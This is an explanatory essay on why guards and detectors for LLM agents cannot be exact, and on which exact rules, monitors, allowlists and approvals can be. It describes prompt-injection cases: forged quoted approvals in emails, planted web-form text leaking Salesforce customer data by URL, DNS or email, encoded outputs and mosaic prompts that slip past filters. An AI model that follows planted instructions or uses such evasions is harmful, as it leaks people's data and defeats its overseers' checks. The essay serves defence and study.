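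3. Give the guard the text and the prompt that produced it. An exact guard returns the right verdict, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.
4. Finally, suppose that a guard errs on only finitely many texts. Some program then consists of this guard plus a list of those texts with the right verdicts, and that program decides the policy. Nobody needs to know the list, because the argument only requires that the program exists. If the policy is undecidable, there is no such program, so the errors must be infinite in number.

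A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so its only errors are false alarms, while a permissive guard never blocks a permitted output, so its only errors are misses. The rest of part (b) follows from this.

An LLM judge is also an algorithm, so the theorem covers it however capable it is. Adding random choices does not help, because for an undecidable policy, every guard that tosses coins is wrong with probability at least one half on at least one output. If the policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can determine for every guard whether it is sound. People can still prove that particular guards are sound, such as the one that blocks everything.

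### Four kinds of policy

**Banned phrases.** The freezer firm could forbid any reply that contains the word "discount". Software can read each reply once and find the word, so this policy has an exact guard. Exact guards also exist for any finite list of phrases and for many patterns, such as one word not directly followed by a certain other word. But the firm's guard could enforce its rule perfectly and still pass a reply that offers "15 per cent off", which the firm also wanted to block.

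**Arithmetic truth.** Another policy forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and permits every true one, including sentences that combine addition and multiplication with phrases such as "for every number". Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that no algorithm can list all the true sentences without including false ones. With an exact guard, a program could make such a list by going through all sentences in order and keeping those the guard passes. This policy therefore has no exact guard, and neither does a policy against false statements on every subject, since that includes arithmetic.

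The theorem rules out only a guard that correctly classifies every statement of arithmetic as true or false. A guard can still check that forty freezers at £4,200 each cost £168,000, and an algorithm can determine whether any arithmetic statement that uses addition but not multiplication is true.

Agents often write programs, and a company may want to block those that would do harm when run. In 1936, Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever finish. The programming newsletter *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* explains that Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost every nontrivial question about what programs do, meaning one whose answer is not the same for all programs.

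For any program Q, one can write a script that runs Q, doing nothing else until Q finishes, and then emails the customer database to a stranger. This script does harm if, and only if, Q finishes. A guard that could judge every such script correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such guard can exist. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions that programs perform, because a program can send an email without ever returning a result.

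Restricting the scripts can make the policy decidable. If every script must finish within a number of steps that software can calculate from the script's text, the guard can run the script in isolation and watch what it does. Without such a limit, running a harmful script will eventually reveal the harm, but a script that has done nothing wrong so far may still do harm later. A check that runs when the script tries to send the email can block it without predicting what the script will do.

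**What a message leads its reader to do.** A policy could also forbid messages that would lead the reader to take a harmful action. Amer and colleagues prove that whether a message would do this is undecidable for an idealised reader who can be instructed to carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A message can give this reader any program to run, so judging messages is at least as hard as judging programs.

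Amer and colleagues point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion, and that an agent does not become the idealised reader just by reading documents. A real agent can hold only a limited amount of text, makes mistakes, and ignores some of the instructions it finds.

### What the theorem leaves open

Every real model has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many outputs. Theorem 1 does not apply to these models, because a table listing the right verdict for each output would be an exact guard.

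Such a table could be impossible to build. A model that chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities can produce 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, far too many to store or judge. Amer and colleagues also prove that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. But neither fact shows that a particular product lacks a practical exact guard, because a short program may give the same verdicts as the table.

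The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. Even if a guard errs on infinitely many texts, the model may almost never write them. For any model, some finite set of texts accounts for all but one in a million of its outputs. A guard that gives the right verdict on each text in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, but there is no general method of constructing it for an undecidable one.

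This is reassuring about accidental errors but much less so about attacks, where the expected loss depends on how often attackers succeed rather than on the average.

### How much this proves about prompt injection

The theorem supports only a small part of the claim that injection detection cannot be guaranteed. Its policies are fixed sets of texts, but the text alone doesn't show whether an agent has followed an injection. The authorised email with the laboratory's record on Monday had the same wording as the one sent on Tuesday because of a planted instruction, so any set of forbidden texts that includes one must include the other.

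A company could instead define its policy on complete records of a session, including who wrote each instruction. Applying the theorem would then require a proof that this policy is undecidable, which Amer and colleagues do not attempt. They discuss prompt injection as a reason companies want to judge outputs by their meaning, and treat an agent's susceptibility to it as separate from their proof about the idealised reader.

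The theorem does apply to one kind of injection, in which the planted text gets an agent to write a program. If the agent can write programs of any length, no guard can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless from its text alone. The same limit applies to programs that the agent writes without any injection.

A stronger reason why detection cannot be guaranteed is missing information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider two situations that look identical to an agent, including everything it has been able to verify. In one, an action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is wrong. Since the agent receives the same information both times, it must act with the same probability p in both. Therefore

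P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses the legitimate request) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these errors has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances will get one of the two situations wrong. Unlike Theorem 1, this result holds for short outputs and for a guard with unlimited computing power.

This extends the argument from identical outputs to everything the agent receives, as in the case of the impostor who asks for the laboratory's record.

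The result holds only if such a pair of situations exists, and the paper's title is broader than its proof. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they do not prove that every deployment contains one. For example, if the freezer firm phones the laboratory on a number it already has, it can usually tell the employee from the impostor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to persist for fully autonomous agents because attackers can invent any number of claims, while each verification method covers only some of them. This expectation is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

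The paper's experiments show how effective an unverified claim can be. An email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked for users who had not authorised it to send anything. Another copy of the model acted as the attacker, writing emails meant to make the assistant reply anyway and revising each one that failed. With up to three series of 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, and its first email worked in 61.4 per cent of cases. Ready-made emails from another of the paper's tests, not tailored to the assistant, succeeded in only 0.67 per cent. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. The attacker's best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases.

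A rule against sending anything when the user has asked only for a summary would have stopped all these attacks, but it would also have made the assistant ignore a real approval quoted in an email. The attacker's success rate therefore applies only to this assistant, though any assistant that cannot check whether such a quotation is real would face the same trade-off.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email, the clause falsely stated that the assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other it said that an automated reply would be fine. Classifiers that saw only the emails did about as well as chance (an AUC of 0.5) at telling them apart. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. This is unsurprising because Prompt Guard 2 is designed to find explicit attempts to override instructions, and neither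 email contains one.

The remaining reasons for doubting a guarantee are not mathematical proofs. One is the NCSC's point, based on how language models work, that they have no firm line between instructions and data. The other is experimental evidence that attackers find texts outside the tested range. Both justify caution about any product that claims to detect all injections, but neither shows that an attack will succeed against a given system.

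### Outputs in code

Banning a fixed set of texts may also be the wrong policy for a company that cares about what the reader learns. *LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can judge every program by its behaviour, then proves a second result that also holds for outputs of limited length.

It assumes that the user can get the model to encode its answer with any reversible rule, such as shifting every letter by three places, and that the check has no access to the rule. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the reader can decode it.

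Suppose some outputs are permitted and others forbidden. For any permitted text, there is a reversible rule that turns a forbidden text into it. A reader might know this rule and use it to recover the forbidden text, so the check has to forbid the permitted text too, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted. The only consistent policies are to permit everything or nothing.

This does not conflict with the exact guard that Amer and colleagues describe for outputs of limited length. Their policy depends only on the text, while Glukhov and colleagues' policy also depends on what the reader can decode.

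The assumption about the reader is very strong. A reply of "Thank you" is too short to carry ten phone numbers unless the decoding rule already contains them, and then the reader learns nothing new from the reply. The proof still allows such rules. Glukhov and colleagues also mention two practical limits on attacks. Models make mistakes when they transform text, although tools that run code can prevent these mistakes, and attackers usually do not know exactly which outputs the check permits.

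Simple codes are still a danger. If the attacker used the planted line in the freezer form to request the phone numbers with every digit replaced by a letter, a filter that looks for phone numbers would miss them. The firm could block replies that contain meaningless strings of letters, but the attacker could then choose a code that looks like ordinary prose.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", which get round any check that judges outputs one at a time. An attacker requests the parts of a ransomware program, each harmless by itself, in separate conversations and then assembles them. Even a guard that judged every output correctly would not prevent this, because each output it passed would be permitted.

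### Checks with limited computing time

Even when a problem is decidable, solving it may take too long. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) therefore ask what an efficient filter can do. Their result on output filters assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take as much computing time to solve as their creator chooses.

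Under this assumption, for every model and prompt there is a second model, about as fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers to harmful prompts are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the first model's answers to the given prompt, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The theorem proves that such a model and such a standard of harm exist, not that companies use them. Applying the standard may also take far more time than is available to either the model or the filter. Ball and colleagues are concerned with long-term effects, such as those of a complicated business plan. An insult is easy to recognise by comparison, so the theorem has little bearing on a toxicity check.

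*Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on a lecture by Gluch, makes a similar point about the paper's companion theorem on input filters. The theorem concerns a malicious model that someone builds around an honest one, and it does not show that every deployed model is already vulnerable. The paper's preprint, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), states its main message more broadly, claiming that leaving judgment to separate filters cannot achieve alignment. The proofs support this claim for the worst case, but they do not give the error rate of any filter on the market.

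### Learning to detect hallucinations

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) shows that every language model must sometimes give wrong answers if the right answers can come from any function a computer can calculate. That result concerns the model that writes the answers. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether a detector can learn to recognise a model that hallucinates.

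In this setting, the detector receives true statements one at a time and can check, for any statement, whether the model can produce it. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, however late.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can learn to spot hallucinations from examples of true statements alone exactly when a learner could identify the full set of true statements from the same examples. Computer scientists have studied this second problem, language identification, since the 1960s, and it is unsolvable for most collections of possible sets.

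Suppose, for example, that the true statements are either all positive whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. The model can output any positive whole number, so it hallucinates exactly when there is a limit. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. Since 1 may be the limit, the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector reports this again, then 3, and so on forever. Every number eventually appears, so there is no limit and the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often.

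Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a different example, sets of multiples such as the even numbers. This example is wrong, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the set. The error does not affect the proof.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate sets if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector can then check whether the model is able to produce each of these statements, and report a hallucination as soon as it finds one that the model can produce. It will never raise a false alarm, and it will eventually detect any model that hallucinates, because one of that model's false statements will appear in the list.

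This supports the common practice of training detectors on labelled errors, but it shows that detection is possible only in a weak sense. The detector may need any number of examples, and there is no way to tell when it has seen enough. It also judges the model as a whole, while a company needs to check the reply it is about to send. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong. This matters in practice because annotators missed many errors even in the standard test sets.

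Checking whether an answer is grounded, meaning supported by given evidence, is easier than checking whether it is true. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, notes that a groundedness check requires only the answer and the evidence, and proves under what conditions an algorithm can perform it. A grounded answer can still be false, for example when the evidence is an outdated price list.

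### Whether the proofs matter in practice

Some computer scientists consider such proofs irrelevant to real software. A 2019 blog post, *the halting problem has nothing to do with computers*, argues that real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm can in principle decide whether their programs finish. By the same reasoning, an exact guard exists in principle for every real model.

The objection is correct that the proof of impossibility does not apply to computers with finite memory, but this gives a company little practical help. A program with one kilobyte of memory can be in more than 10^2,400 states, too many to check. According to the blog post itself, a decidable problem can be infeasible for real computers. Whether a practical guard exists depends on the policy and on the programs the agent writes.

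A better objection is that real cases are usually easier than the worst case. In 2011 Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, urged computer scientists to give up their "unsolvability phobia". He argued that most real programs finish for simple reasons, because programmers rarely rely on deep ones. A tool called Terminator can therefore prove that many of them finish, although no tool can do so for every program.

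Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection mathematically in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that, in the worst case, every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as desired, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of input lengths. If a model hallucinates often in practice, the cause is the data or the method. The inevitability theorem does not explain it because, like Theorem 1, it counts errors without measuring how often they occur.

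Both replies are weaker when someone is looking for the difficult cases. Unlike an honest programmer, an attacker has a reason to write a script whose behaviour is hard to predict. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where malware writers deliberately make their programs hard to analyse. An attacker may also start with an input that customers would almost never send.

If a supplier promises to block every harmful program and no harmless one by reading the code alone, a buyer can ask which assumption of the theorem does not apply. The supplier may, for example, limit how long the programs can run, or may mean only that the error rate is low. If the theorem does apply, a better model will not make the promise true.

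Output checks can be useful despite these proofs. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can recognise every computer virus, but antivirus software has stopped a great many. A toxicity check that catches 90 per cent of abusive replies prevents most of the harm, even if it would misjudge texts that the agent will never write.

Undecidability does not prevent proofs about particular systems either. Amer and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel that engineers have formally verified. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but those engineers only needed a proof for one. Some tools analyse whole classes of programs and miss no violations of the kind they look for, though they raise some false alarms. A company can likewise narrow what its agent is able to do until a simple rule covers every case.

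## Rules that can be enforced exactly

The freezer firm could forbid its agent to email anyone outside the company. Software can enforce this rule without error because it only has to compare the address on each proposed email with a list. The check doesn't depend on what the message means or whether a stranger's instructions led the agent to write it. A rule against harmful emails would require a person or a program to judge every message, and some of those judgments could be wrong.

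Amer and colleagues prove a theorem about this difference. Besides guards, which examine an output before anyone uses it, they consider monitors. A monitor watches a program's actions while it runs and can stop the program before its next action. Given a list of forbidden actions, the monitor applies a single rule:

stop the program if its next action is on the list; otherwise, let it continue.

This monitor is exact. It prevents every action on the list and never stops a program that keeps to the permitted ones. This works even for scripts that no guard could judge from their text. The theorem has three conditions:

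- Someone has listed the harmful actions in a form that software can recognise.
- The monitor sees every action.
- It can stop each action before it takes effect.

The monitor loses its advantage when the harm lies in the content that an action delivers. Software can recognise the action "send an email", but to recognise "send an email containing a falsehood" it must judge the text. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy on delivered texts is undecidable, no monitor is exact either. A program that only writes a file, an ordinary operation, can still do harm through what it writes. If the file is itself a program, a monitor that watches it run can at least stop it from doing anything on the list of forbidden actions.

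### Rules about tool calls

Ray asks which rules a gate can enforce on an agent that uses tools. The gate receives each proposed tool call and a record of the calls that have already run, then decides whether to allow the new one. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments.

| Rule | What the gate has to know | Can the gate be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | Whether the text contains personal data | No, because this takes a fallible judge |
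| Never pay one recipient more than a fixed amount per day | Recipients, amounts and the date | Yes, with a trusted clock |
| Send nothing after the user has withdrawn access | Whether the user has withdrawn access | Yes |

To enforce the payment limit, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. It allows a new payment if

amount already paid today + new amount ≤ limit.

If the freezer firm limits refunds to £500 a day per customer, someone who has already received £450 that day can get another £50 but not £60.

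Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule has two properties. Every violation must happen at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it, and the gate must be able to detect from its records that the next call would be that point. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" lacks the first property. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment would disrupt legitimate business, and allowing it is irreversible. A company could instead enforce a stricter rule that requires the confirmation before the payment.

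Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a detector, but they do not help against the gate, because the theorem covers every possible sequence of proposed calls. The gate blocks the £60 refund however many times the agent proposes it.

If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether it would ever block anything. An algorithm can determine this if counters only go up and the gate compares them only with fixed limits. A company that uses only rules of this simpler kind, such as spending limits, can therefore have software check that each rule is able to block something.

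### Salesforce's list of trusted addresses

In July 2025, the security firm Noma Security reported to Salesforce that text planted in a web enquiry form could make an Agentforce agent send customer data to an outside server. The flaw, named ForcedLeak, is rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News.

Salesforce's main fix was a list of permitted web addresses. The company began enforcing it on all its agents' output on 8 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The software removes any address that isn't on the list, including the addresses of images, which a browser would otherwise load without a click. It does this whether the agent wrote the address by mistake or because a stranger told it to.

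The repair therefore does not depend on recognising the injection. Salesforce described it as a control that works "after a successful prompt injection". The company did not claim to have solved prompt injection, which it called "a complex and evolving area" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

An earlier list of permitted domains had been part of the problem, because one domain on it had expired and anybody could have bought it for as little as $5. A correctly working check against that list would still have let the data out to an attacker who bought the domain. Salesforce took the domain back as part of the repair. The theorem's first condition can therefore fail without any change to the software, if a domain changes owner after someone adds it to the list.

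The list also makes the agents less useful. TechNadu warned in *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* that it could affect agents that link to another company's documentation or show external images. Under Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, administrators must enter each outside source by hand before the assistant can fully use it. Salesforce's sample entry is docs.google.com, where anyone with an account can publish a document. Broad entries save administrators work but give attackers more places to exploit, and PromptArmor advises against wildcard entries that admit sites with content from untrusted users.

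A control that does not cover every route can be bypassed, as a set of flaws called SalesBleed showed in 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs again used a web form to make an agent leak customer data. This time the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up domain names, so removing untrusted addresses did not stop the leak. Salesforce closed the gap on 18 August 2026, almost a year after it had started to enforce its list of trusted addresses.

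### Asking a person first

A list of web addresses does not stop an agent from leaking data by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) reported that text planted in a Salesforce enquiry form could make an agent email customer data to outsiders. The security firm Capsule Security found the flaw and named it PipeLeak. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated summary, describes the flaw as exploited in practice, but the other reports mention only demonstrations by researchers.

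Salesforce already had a suitable control. According to its *Security Advisories*, it switched on human confirmation for ten named actions in August 2025, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and changing a customer's contact details. Salesforce described the measure as applying to all its standard actions, but sending an email was not among the ten. According to longform.social, when Capsule reported PipeLeak, Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific", which Capsule disputed, and pointed out that customers could turn on confirmation. Salesforce later said that confirmation was now on by default for email actions, according to Claw Times.

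Software can enforce the rule "send no email until a person has approved it" exactly, but that person can still approve an email that should not be sent. If 1 enquiry in 10,000 comes from an attacker, an employee who has to review every reply will see about 10,000 harmless ones for each attack, and few people read the ten-thousandth draft as carefully as the first. Salesforce told customers to expect more frequent requests for confirmation.

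Amer and colleagues argue, without measuring this, that a person can keep approving operations after they stop examining what the operations are for. They want reviewers to have enough information, time and authority to refuse. For an email, the information should include the recipient and the complete text, taken directly from the tool call, because injected instructions may also influence a summary written by the agent.

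The protection that approval gives also depends on who approves. In a customer chat, the agent may ask the customer to confirm an action. This protects an honest customer against text planted by someone else, but it is useless if the customer is the attacker.

### Limits for the freezer firm

The firm can make the consequences of an injection smaller with rules that involve no judgement at all.

| Rule | Example | Cost | What can still go wrong |
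|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | The agent answers with one of eight prepared letters | It cannot answer unusual questions | It picks the wrong letter |
| Limited recipients | Customer data goes only to addresses on file | New contacts have to wait for an employee | Data goes to a permitted address for a bad reason |
| Limited amounts | The agent opens one customer record per enquiry | Some legitimate tasks need several | An attacker sends many enquiries |
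| Least privilege | The enquiry agent can read the price list but no customer records | It cannot answer questions about existing orders | The agent misuses the access it still has |

The protection from a fixed format is easy to calculate. A choice among eight letters conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Ten random ten-digit phone numbers contain about 332 bits, so even an attacker with complete control over the agent would need at least 111 letters to extract them through the choice of letter, whereas a single free-text reply could contain them all.

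The limit on recipients stops the impostor who claims to work at the university laboratory and asks for its record, because the agent can send the record to the address on file but not to the one in the form. The rule applies equally to a real employee, so nobody has to tell the two apart, but the employee has to wait.

The same rule would not stop Tuesday's leak, in which planted text got the agent to send the laboratory's record to a repair contractor. If the firm has put the contractor on its list so that the manager's request on Monday can succeed, Tuesday's email goes through too. To prevent the leak, the firm would need another rule, such as allowing only a manager to start a transfer to a contractor.

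Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Zenity's researchers pointed out that they could have used their planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. A good detector makes a successful attack less likely, and narrower access limits the damage if one succeeds. Salesforce's policies against bulk queries help only if a company sets the limit low enough, since a query for ten records would hardly count as bulk.

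Restrictions can also do harm. Suppose a fault in one freezer model puts stored vaccines at risk, and a restriction stops the agent from warning a hospital because the hospital's contact person has a new address. Amer and colleagues argue more generally that withholding a warning is itself dangerous, so a company cannot assume that blocking more is always safer.

### Following the data

A more flexible kind of rule depends on where information came from. Microsoft's specification for controlling agents lets a company attach security labels to data and clearances to tools, which software can compare exactly. When the freezer agent reads the laboratory's record, software could label the record "confidential" and then refuse to pass it to any tool not cleared for confidential data.

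A language model mixes everything it reads. If the agent has read both the stranger's enquiry and the laboratory's record, software cannot tell which of them influenced a particular sentence in its reply. To be safe, the reply has to inherit the labels of both. After reading one confidential record, the agent could no longer answer a stranger in the same session, even about opening hours. Starting a new session for every enquiry reduces this problem, but the agent loses the information from earlier sessions.

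Another option is to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, as PlanGuard does, but still give that model the facts it needs. A second model, which has no tools, reads the enquiry and fills in a form with a product from the catalogue, a quantity and a delivery date. Software checks that each entry has the right type. The planning model decides what to do from the employee's request and these entries. It never receives the stranger's words, and the form has no field for the planted request for ten phone numbers. CaMeL, a 2025 system that Ray cites as an architectural defence, also separates planning from untrusted text.

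The stranger can still influence the entries. He might get the reading model to enter 400 freezers instead of 40, although he could have asked for 400 openly. The design also fails on enquiries that do not fit the form, such as a question about installing a freezer on a ship. Adding a field for "other remarks" would solve that, but if the planning model reads the field, the stranger can give it instructions again.

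### Figures that the model does not write

The simplest exact rule against hallucinations is to keep the model from writing figures. The model writes a reply with gaps for the price, the quantity and the total. Ordinary software copies the price from the firm's records, multiplies it by the quantity, 40, and inserts the total, £168,000. The model cannot misquote the price because it never writes it, but it can still choose the wrong product, and the record can be out of date.

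If the model does write the figures, software can check the calculation afterwards, but a correct calculation can still contain wrong figures. For example, a total of £142,800 for forty freezers may correctly include a 15 per cent discount that the model invented. To catch this, the firm would need a second rule that compares every discount with its price list. Such rules work best for items that have their own field in a record, unlike a sentence such as "We usually manage to deliver before Easter", which contains no figure to compare.

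Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, build a larger system around such checks. They work at FlowX.AI, a company that sells software for AI agents. For each value that a model extracts from a document, the system asks four questions and adds up the weights of those it can answer with yes:

- Does the value appear in the document? (0.30)
- Does it stand next to the right label, such as "Total Due"? (0.40)
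- Does it have the right format? (0.15)
- Is it within a plausible range? (0.15)

In one example, the document gives a total of €1,234.56. A correct copy scores 1.00, while €1,243.56, with two digits swapped, scores about 0.30. Each test follows fixed rules, but the system combines the tests into a score and compares it with a threshold. The result is therefore still an estimate, even though no language model is involved.

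Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, the collection of model-written answers with human labels.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0.627 |
| Exact and approximate matches, with arithmetic checks | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge | 0.843 |
| Average of the matching score and the Claude judge's score | 0.841 |

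The rules were much worse than either judge, and averaging their score with a judge's did not improve on the judge alone. At the chosen threshold, the rules caught 84 per cent of the bad answers. The published precision implies that they also flagged about 64 per cent of the good ones. About 19 per cent of the answers they passed contained a hallucination.

Răduță and colleagues consider the method strong on texts written from structured records, where it had an F1 of 0.776. But their results imply that about 64 per cent of these texts were bad, so flagging every text would have given about the same F1, 0.78. The AUC of 0.667 is a better guide, and it shows only a modest ability to tell good texts from bad. A threshold chosen for these texts alone might have done better. The method should also work better on single values such as an invoice total, which it was designed for, than on the whole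 paragraphs used in this test.

The title fails this test. Răduță and colleagues define "zero hallucination" as a property that a system enforces, rather than one that a model has, but they acknowledge that some hallucinations will still get through. They tested only two of their full system's six layers. A system can come close to what the title claims when software copies a price from a record, as long as "hallucination" means a departure from that record.

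### Combining rules with detectors

Detectors are still needed alongside exact rules. An agent restricted to a list of permitted addresses and a spending limit can still insult a customer or make a false claim about how quiet the freezers are.

Microsoft's specification supports both. Classifiers and LLM judges can add their scores to a rule's input before the rule runs. The rule then allows the action, warns, refuses, or passes the case to a person. The freezer firm could refuse every email to an address that isn't on file, whatever the scores, and send an otherwise permitted email to an employee for review if an injection detector scores it above 0.3.

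The exact rules still hold when an attacker fools a detector, provided the detector can only add restrictions. If a low detector score can lift a restriction, that rule becomes as unreliable as the detector.

Rules can also reduce the number of cases a detector has to judge. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, a check on a million tool calls a day raises about 20,000 false alarms. If fixed limits make most of those calls harmless and only 5,000 emails still need checking, the same detector raises about 100. The firm could then tolerate the extra false alarms from a lower threshold, which would catch more attacks.

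### Wording an assurance

A promise that "our agent does not leak data" combines several claims that rest on different evidence. Amer and colleagues recommend naming the policy and the actions it covers, stating what the monitor must be able to see and stop, and separating proven claims from measured results. Ray adds that a supplier should report the miss rate and false positive rate at the setting it uses, not just an AUC. The supplier should also describe the examples used to set the threshold, the attacks it accounts for, and whether the agent behaves differently after a block.

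An assurance from the freezer firm might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Exact rule | The agent cannot email customer data to an address that is not on file. All its email passes through one gateway, which sends nothing if the check fails. |
| Ordinary errors | Staff reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen replies from October and found unsupported statements in 12, or 0.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.2 to 0.7). |
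| Attacks | In 300 test scenarios, no attacker got the agent to enter false data in a customer record. Each had ten attempts and knew the rules. For scenarios of this kind, the success rate is probably below 1 per cent. |
| Not covered | Data sent to a permitted address for a bad reason, and attackers with more attempts or better methods. |
| Responsibility | The head of sales reviews the address list every month and can switch the agent off. |

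This assurance is less impressive than a promise of no leaks, but a customer can check each line and notice when one stops being true. It should include the monthly review because the exact rule depends on an accurate list of permitted addresses, and a contractor's address may stay on that list for years after they leave the business.
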